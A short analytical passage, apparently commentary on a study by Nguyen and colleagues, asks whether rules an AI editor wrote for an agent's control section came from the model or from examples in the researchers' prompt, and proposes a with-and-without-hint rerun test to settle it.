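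Nguyen and colleagues' control section is a harder case because the same model wrote the rules and used them. It learned to skip a repeated action that had done nothing, open closed containers before taking things from them, check that it was holding an object before placing it, and stop once it had reached the goal. The researchers' description of the section already gives similar examples: never repeat a failed action, verify before finishing, and know when to stop. Only the rule about containers is clearly new. The researchers gave the editor separate instructions for each section, and if those instructions included the examples, people had already outlined most of the successful component.

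Even if the prompt contained a hint, the editor might have had the same idea without it. To test this, researchers could return to the version saved just before the edit and repeat that step perhaps 20 times with the hint and 20 times without it. If a similar component appeared in 15 of the runs with the hint and 14 of the runs without it, the hint made little difference. If those counts were 15 and 2, most of the credit would belong to the person who wrote the hint. This test would take far less computation than rerunning the loop, since counting how often the component appears doesn't require any benchmark tests.
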